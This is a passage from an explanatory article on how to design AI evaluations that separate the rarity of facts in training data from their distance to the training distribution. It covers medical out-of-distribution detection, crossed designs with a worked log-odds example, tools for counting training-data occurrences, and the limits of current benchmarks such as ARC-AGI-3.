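| Corrected distance, PATT | 82.6% | 45.6% |

The comparison is approximate because the methods used different training data. Udayangani and colleagues also define the false-alarm rate the other way round, as the share of foreign images the model accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. But their figures for outlier exposure and for Wang and colleagues' method match those Wang and colleagues reported, so it is unclear which definition Udayangani and colleagues used.

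Even at a false-alarm rate of 45.6%, a system that received 1,000 known images and 10 foreign ones would flag about 456 of the known images to catch 9 or 10 of the foreign ones. These averages don't show how many of the false alarms involve rare classes. Udayangani and colleagues plotted errors by class for a simpler baseline and found that it confused tail classes with foreign images substantially more often than other classes.

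### Unseen diseases and different equipment

A medical classifier may encounter diseases that were not in its training data. *NCDD* (2024), which studies endoscopy of the digestive tract, points out that models trained on a fixed set of abnormalities can't be expected to flag rare or emerging diseases. One alternative is to train a model only on normal tissue and flag anything different. This requires no examples of rare diseases, but the model can't distinguish a known rare disease from an unknown one. The boundary between normal and abnormal tissue is also often blurry, as *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) notes in its comparison of 23 anomaly detectors on microscope images of tissue.

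In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) designed tests that separate new classes from changes in equipment. They trained classifiers on collections of medical images in which the most common class had 50 times as many examples as the rarest. One collection showed colorectal cancer tissue and another showed skin lesions.

| What differs from the training data | Colorectal tissue | Skin lesions |
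|---|---|---|
| The class | Normal colon lining, debris and empty background | Moles |
| Mainly the technique | Lung cancer tissue with a different stain | Smartphone photographs of similar skin cancers |
| The body part or specimen as well | Cervical smears | Diabetic foot ulcers |
| Everything | Everyday photographs | Everyday photographs |

A foreign input need not be rare in the world. Normal colon lining and moles, which were among the withheld classes, are very common, but these classifiers had no training examples of them. The list of skin classes includes melanoma among both the known and the withheld classes, presumably by mistake.

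Their detector combines three classifiers with a separate network that only distinguishes known images from foreign ones. One classifier favours common classes, one favours rare classes and one favours neither. Compared with earlier methods, the detector reduced the mean false-alarm rate by 36.9% on colorectal tissue, 13.0% on skin lesions and 8.5% on images of the retina. We can't tell from a mean whether it improved more on unseen classes or on unfamiliar equipment.

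It is also debatable whether a detector should flag a known disease in an image from a different device, and benchmarks can require opposite answers. Anudeep and Sundaresan count the smartphone photographs as foreign, so a detector gets credit for flagging them even if the classifier could have named the cancer. The benchmark Wang and colleagues used sorts images by what they show, so a picture of a known class from another collection does not count as foreign.

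Suppose a hospital replaces the scanner it uses for stomach biopsies, and the new one produces slightly different colours. A distance score could flag every patient with a common inflammation, even though the classifier still recognises it. The same score could miss a rare tumour in an image from the old scanner if its features were close to those of a common finding. Lowering the threshold to catch the tumour would flag even more harmless colour changes. To avoid this, the hospital could add images of common findings from the new scanner to the training data, but these would not help the classifier recognise the tumour.

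## How to design an evaluation that tests each

The hospital with the new scanner has four kinds of image to worry about: common and rare findings, each from the old machine and the new one. If it measures accuracy on all four, it can see how much the classifier loses to rarity, how much it loses to distance, and whether the two together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. A test that includes every combination of two factors has a crossed design. The same design works for the questions about birthplaces:

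1. Choose the unit to count, which for a birthplace is the person and the place together.
2. Count that unit in the training data, or in the best available substitute.
3. Choose a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the counts, and fix it before looking at any errors.
4. Match the common and rare items for difficulty.
5. Ask about every person in both a near and a far form.
6. Fit a statistical model that includes an interaction term.

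The third step is easy to break by accident. When Voigt and colleagues varied how often each kind of formula appeared in training, they estimated how crowded a formula's surroundings were from its average distance to its five nearest neighbours. This is a sensible way to spread a sample evenly, but an evaluator who used it to measure rarity would find that rarity correlated with distance whatever the model did, because both would come from the same measurement.

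Asking about the same people in both forms means that differences between people can't explain the effect of distance. Testing rarity requires comparing different people, since nobody is both famous and obscure, so matching for difficulty matters most there. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much controlling for difficulty can change a result. The study used eight language models that differ only in the year of the web pages they were trained on, and sorted 16,239 multiple-choice questions by how much the likelihood of the question and its answer varied from year to year. After full training, other models did 7.3 percentage points better on the most variable questions than on the least variable ones, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The gap fell to 3.7 points when the comparison was between questions of similar difficulty, and to 1.4 after two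 further controls for difficulty.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions of each kind and gets these invented results:

| | Near | Far | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Rare | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Cost of rarity | 20 points | 40 points | |

Rarity costs twice as many points on far questions as on near ones, which looks like a strong interaction. Now convert each accuracy p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

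log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Common | ln(95/5) = 2.94 | ln(80/20) = 1.39 |
| Rare | ln(75/25) = 1.10 | ln(40/60) = −0.41 |
| Cost of rarity | 1.85 | 1.79 |

On this scale rarity costs about 1.8 both times, and the interaction has almost vanished. The usual statistical model for right and wrong answers, logistic regression, works with log-odds:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + β₃RD

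R is 1 for a rare item and 0 for a common one, and D is 1 for a far item and 0 for a near one. The four accuracies give β₀ = 2.94, β₁ = −1.85, β₂ = −1.56 and an interaction term, β₃, of 0.05.

Whether rarity and distance interact therefore depends on what one expects to see if they don't:

| If rarity and distance each | Expected accuracy on rare, far questions |
|---|---|
| subtract a fixed number of points | 60% |
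| multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor | 63% |
| subtract a fixed amount from the log-odds | 39% |

The observed 40% is far below the first two figures and almost equal to the third. Percentage points suit a hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect, because 40 extra errors in 100 cases are twice as bad as 20. Log-odds make more sense for a researcher who assumes each question has an underlying difficulty, because a drop from 95% to 75% may take as large an increase in difficulty as a drop from 80% to 40%. It is best to report both measures.

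Some interactions between rarity and distance appear on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. This happens if rarity makes no difference to accuracy on near questions but lowers it on far ones. It also happens if rare items score lower than common ones on near questions but higher on far ones. The first case is an exception if rare and common items both get perfect scores on near questions, because those questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

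The example also has too few questions to estimate β₃ precisely. With 200 per cell, and treating all the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for β₃ runs from about −0.8 to 0.9. The effect of rarity on the odds could therefore differ more than twofold between near and far questions without the test detecting it. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the common, near cell, which contains only 10 wrong answers, so harder questions in that cell would help more than extra questions elsewhere. Rarity raises the error rate by 20 percentage points more on far questions than on near ones, with an interval from about 9 to 31.

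A real analysis should change the model in a few ways. Each person appears in two questions, so it needs a term for the person. The logarithm of the count and the measured distance can replace the two categories, which avoids an arbitrary line between rare and common. With multiple-choice questions, some right answers are guesses, and Su and colleagues correct for this with

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

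An accuracy of 40% on questions with four options then becomes 20%.

### Counting occurrences

If a model's training data is public, an evaluator can search it. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that counts how often any phrase appears in trillions of tokens and finds documents that contain a given combination of phrases. The engine sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes of web text in about 50 days on one machine.

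An exact count covers only the string searched. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often diseases and symptoms occur together, notes that capital letters and a leading space change the count, and that infini-gram finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. The evaluator in the example would have to search for "Coetzee", "J. M. Coetzee" and "the novelist", although "the novelist" usually refers to someone else.

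*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) counts entities instead. It labels about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in the English Wikipedia, using editors' links, software that recognises names, and software that works out what words like "the team" refer to. "Buffalo" can then count as the football team in one sentence and as the city in the next. When string searches used lists of alternative names, the share of passages about the right entity fell further down the results, to as low as 27%. With the labels, it stayed above 97%.

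Gottesman and colleagues also trained 12 small models, with at most a billion parameters each, on this text, so anyone can look up how often and when an entity appeared during a model's training. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the models scored 7.4% overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur together. They also learned facts better from passages that named the entity than from those that only referred to it indirectly, so a pronoun should perhaps count for less than a name.

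Another tool, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), starts from the model's answer. It takes a response from an OLMo model, finds long and unusual stretches that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A missing match is also weak evidence that the training data contains no source for the answer. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source of a piece of code first once someone has renamed the variables, because every new name interrupts the match.

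For closed models, evaluators have to use proxies for frequency in the training data, such as page views, search results or counts from another corpus. These can be good enough to rank items by frequency. *FreqBLiMP* sorts words by published estimates of their frequency in English rather than by counts from the models' own data, and every model it tests still gives steadily lower likelihoods to sentences with rarer words.

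A person's sense of what is obscure is probably the worst proxy for rarity in training data. WoFBench, a half-joking test from 2026, has 17 questions about *Wings of Fire*, a series of children's fantasy novels. Its maker knew the books mainly from hearing them discussed at home and expected the questions to be hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro all scored close to 100%, and one of the two young fans who took it did noticeably worse. Details of a popular series are obscure to most adults, but fans write about them at length online, and all of that writing may be in a model's training data.

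Another flaw, also common in more serious tests, is that a model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the questions, and a model is likely to ask about things that models know. The fans and the models could also have given the same wrong answer without anyone noticing. Counting how often the names in each question occur in an open corpus would have taken a few minutes and could have shown beforehand that the questions were easy.

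### Measuring distance

The most direct measure is the distance to the nearest training example. Voigt and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they had listed every formula. When the test formulas came from a different distribution, the ones a model solved were on average closer to its training data than the ones it failed on. When the training and test samples were both varied, there was almost no such difference. Distance to the nearest example therefore predicted errors only when some test items were far from the training data.

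With ordinary text, a measure based only on content would miss the difference between a direct question and its reverse. It therefore makes sense to use at least two measures, one for content and one for form, and to report which predicts the errors.

Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to find helpful sentences, offer a measure that comes from the model itself. For a training document x and the model's score f for a particular answer, the estimate is

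influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

∇L(x) is the direction in which the document changes the model's parameters, and ∇f is the direction that changes the score for the answer. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. Deleting the document, retraining the model and comparing the results would give an exact measurement, but doing this for each document takes far too much compute.

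In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of them showed how to calculate a slope with a formula or in code.

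For a sum, then, the distance that matters is from the question to an explanation of the procedure, not to the nearest text with the same answer. The evidence is limited because Ruis and colleagues could rank only a sample of the training data, made many approximations and tested only types of sum that the models usually got right. When they checked the method on a smaller fine-tuning set, removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

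Influence also depends on rarity, so it isn't a pure measure of distance. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing one changes little, so each probably has a small influence, while a document that is the only source of a fact may have a large one.

### Why likelihood mixes the two

The likelihood a model assigns to a statement is the easiest measure of how unfamiliar the statement is, and computing it doesn't require access to the training data. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) uses likelihood to define the long tail. The researchers wrote 417 logical rules, such as that a person who is allergic to an ingredient can't eat a dish containing it. A language model generated values for one variable at a time, and a small model, LLaMA-7B, ranked them by likelihood. The least likely values were used for long-tail statements and the most likely for common ones. The dataset, LINT,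 has 108,000 statements, half of each kind. One common statement is that an organisation with a branch in the Great Lakes region has an office in North America. Its long-tail counterpart is that an organisation with a branch in the Tarapacá region has an office in South America.

GPT-4 judged 23.6% of the common statements and 18.7% of the long-tail ones correctly. These scores are low partly because it had to be right on all 13 wordings of each question. People scored about 83% and 82%, but they answered in one format and could use a search engine. Their similar scores on the two sets therefore show that the long-tail facts were easy to look up, not that the two sets were equally hard to reason about.

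The definition doesn't distinguish between the reasons a sentence can be unlikely, because log-likelihood is a sum over the sentence's words. A rare name such as "Tarapacá" lowers the sum, but so does a strange order of common words or an extra clause. A statement that is rare but close to the training distribution can have the same likelihood as one that is common but far from it, so LINT can't show which property lowered GPT-4's score by five points. The researchers acknowledge that counting how often the facts occur in training data would be a way to check the role of memorisation.

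Low likelihood is also a poor guide to errors. In *FreqBLiMP*, models chose between correct and incorrect sentences, and their accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. A rare word lowers the likelihood of both sentences, but the model only has to give the correct one a higher likelihood than the incorrect one.

### Removing data and rewriting questions

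The strongest control is to change the training data. Similarity pruning does this for distance, and it should always come with a comparison model that lost the same amount of data at random. To cross the two factors, researchers would need four training sets. If they wrote 1,000 short texts about each invented person's birthplace, the sets could be:

| | Many wordings | One wording |
|---|---|---|
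| Many texts | 1,000 texts in 100 wordings | 1,000 copies of one text |
| Few texts | 100 texts in 100 wordings | 100 copies of one text |

Each model would then answer the same questions, in a wording that appears in none of the sets, so question difficulty couldn't differ between cells. Varied wordings make it more likely that some text comes close to the question, but the researchers should measure this rather than assume it. The method is too expensive for all but small models. Larger experiments usually remove a whole category of text. Su and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Shao and colleagues in which removing documents that contain the same text in two languages harmed translation but largely spared question answering and reasoning across languages.

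When retraining is impossible, evaluators can rewrite the test items without changing their meaning, as LINGOLY-TOO does by changing the spelling. But the new version may be harder in itself. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes disguised versions of a well-known test in which models rearrange coloured blocks. In one version, an object could "feast" another, which goes against normal English, and another version replaced words with random strings that people would also struggle to follow. A low score on such puzzles doesn't show that the model had only memorised the originals.

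Any rewording of a question changes some of a model's answers. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a test in which an early version of ChatGPT changed 20 to 40% of its answers when the questions were paraphrased. An evaluator should therefore write two familiar versions of each item along with the unfamiliar one. The difference between the two familiar versions shows how much answers vary from rewording alone, and only a larger drop on the unfamiliar version is evidence that distance matters.

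### Human scores, dates and tools

Human scores can show whether a rewritten item is harder for people, but people and models may find different items hard. Fodor points to GPQA, a set of science questions. Human experts outscored non-experts by a factor of four on the hardest questions and two on the easier ones, while models scored about the same on both. The human participants also need the same information and tools as the model, which they did not have in LINT.

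Comparing models with different training cut-off dates can vary exposure while keeping the question fixed. If a town elected a mayor in 2021, a model trained only on web pages from 2020 has no exposures to the result, while a model of the same design trained on pages from 2022 may have many. The eight models that Su and colleagues used cover every year from 2017 to 2024 and share one architecture and training method, so they allow this comparison for any event in those years. Later pages also include texts that closely resemble the question, so distance falls as exposure rises. Cut-off dates are most useful for ensuring that a model's training data can't contain an answer.

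Comparing models trained on web pages from before and after a benchmark's release can also show whether its questions leaked. If copies had spread online, the models trained on later pages should give its answers a higher probability. Su and colleagues found no sign of this in their eight models.

Finally, an evaluation should include runs with and without tools. A tool can help a lot with a rare language, as EsoLang-Bench showed, and the software around a model can matter as much for new puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

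OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent software. The games were equally new in the low-scoring and high-scoring runs. Someone who saw only the low scores might have blamed the games' novelty for mistakes that came largely from forgetting.

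### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models because it is secret, and even a complete copy of the web wouldn't be enough to determine what that data contains.

Synthetic data can make public counts of a fact misleading. A developer can have a model rewrite one web page in a hundred ways and add all the versions to the training data. A fact found only on that page is then neither rare nor far from the training distribution, although it looks like both in every public count. Ruis and colleagues also cite evidence that training on rephrased test questions can raise scores without being caught by the usual checks for copied text.

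Those checks also have problems. Xu and colleagues cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and call the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occur in a web corpus. They found heavy overlap for several well-known tests, with up to 40% for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. But for reading comprehension tests they checked the passages, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A match therefore confirms that the passage is online but doesn't show whether the questions and answers are.

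Post-training is the second reason. It accounted for 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on, or about 0.03%. When the model solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one of its calculations word for word in the post-training data. A search of the pretraining text alone could have missed it. Developers also reward models for good answers on large numbers of tasks, and outsiders rarely know which tasks. A model may have practised thousands of times on a puzzle format that hardly exists on the web.

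When a model's training data is closed, evaluators can partly work around the problem by first running the whole evaluation on a model with open data. If the closed model makes the same pattern of errors on the same items, counts from the open model's data are probably a fair substitute. If the closed model does well on items that are rare in every open corpus, it may have seen them more often in training or it may generalise better, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

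### What current tests vary

No widely used benchmark crosses rarity with distance, but most lean towards one of them:

| Test | What it mainly varies | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Rarity of facts, in plain questions | Exposures to each fact |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Rarity, distance and difficulty together | The share of each |
| LINGOLY-TOO | Distance in spelling, across common and rare languages | Amount of training text in each language |
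| EsoLang-Bench | Rarity and design of the language | Difficulty of the language itself |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Distance, with familiar basic concepts | Practice on similar games |
| Open mathematical problems | Nothing systematically, though the answer has no exposures | Distance from known methods |

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains short questions with a single correct answer. The questions are ordinary in form, so wrong answers mostly reflect facts that the model lacks or can't recall. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many subjects. Some require an obscure fact and others a long derivation, and the total score combines both kinds.

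Both tests are also flawed as measures of rarity or distance because their makers favoured questions that models of the time got wrong. Questions chosen this way may be hard for any reason, including ambiguous wording and mistakes in the answer key. They also make the next model look better than it is, because the earlier models got some of them wrong by chance. To study causes, evaluators should choose questions by their counts and distances and accept that models will answer many of them correctly.

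The ARC-AGI tests come closest to varying distance alone. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured-grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 uses the games described above. Both rely on basic ideas that are common everywhere, such as objects and counting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, hides the test items. It calibrated the games on people, who can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

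*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning. Keeping test items secret guarantees that the exact puzzles are new, but they can still be close to the training data, because developers can study the public puzzles and generate thousands more in the same style to train on.

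*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model and no internet access. Its agents tested ideas about each game's rules in short bursts of moves and wrote down what they had confirmed or ruled out. They seem to have learned the games on the spot, since the system did no training on the test games. But one submitted version used a model that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, which may also have brought the games closer to the model's training distribution, so it is hard to tell which explains the score. Testing the same system before and after that training, on games whose similarity to the training games has been measured, would separate the two explanations.

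Open mathematical problems test a model on answers that can't have been in its training data, because no proof existed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece when any single link is cut, it has loops that together use every link exactly twice. The same model at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people find much easier than such a proof, so neither result measures distance from the training distribution in general.

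Material on the rest of the problem was common. Mathematicians had studied the conjecture for decades, and the training data probably contained its statement, many partial results and a list of failed approaches. Nobody knows how far the proof lies from this material. It could combine standard steps in a new order or depend on an idea with no close precedent in the literature. We can't infer this distance from how long a problem has been open, because that also depends on how many people tried to solve it and what they thought of trying.

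To measure distance, evaluators could choose the problems before a model attempts them, so that failures count as well as successes, and ask specialists which existing methods seem closest. After the attempts, they could break each proof into steps and count how often each step, and each pair of steps, already appeared in published proofs. A proof made of common steps in common pairs would count as near the training distribution, even if the problem had been open for fifty years.
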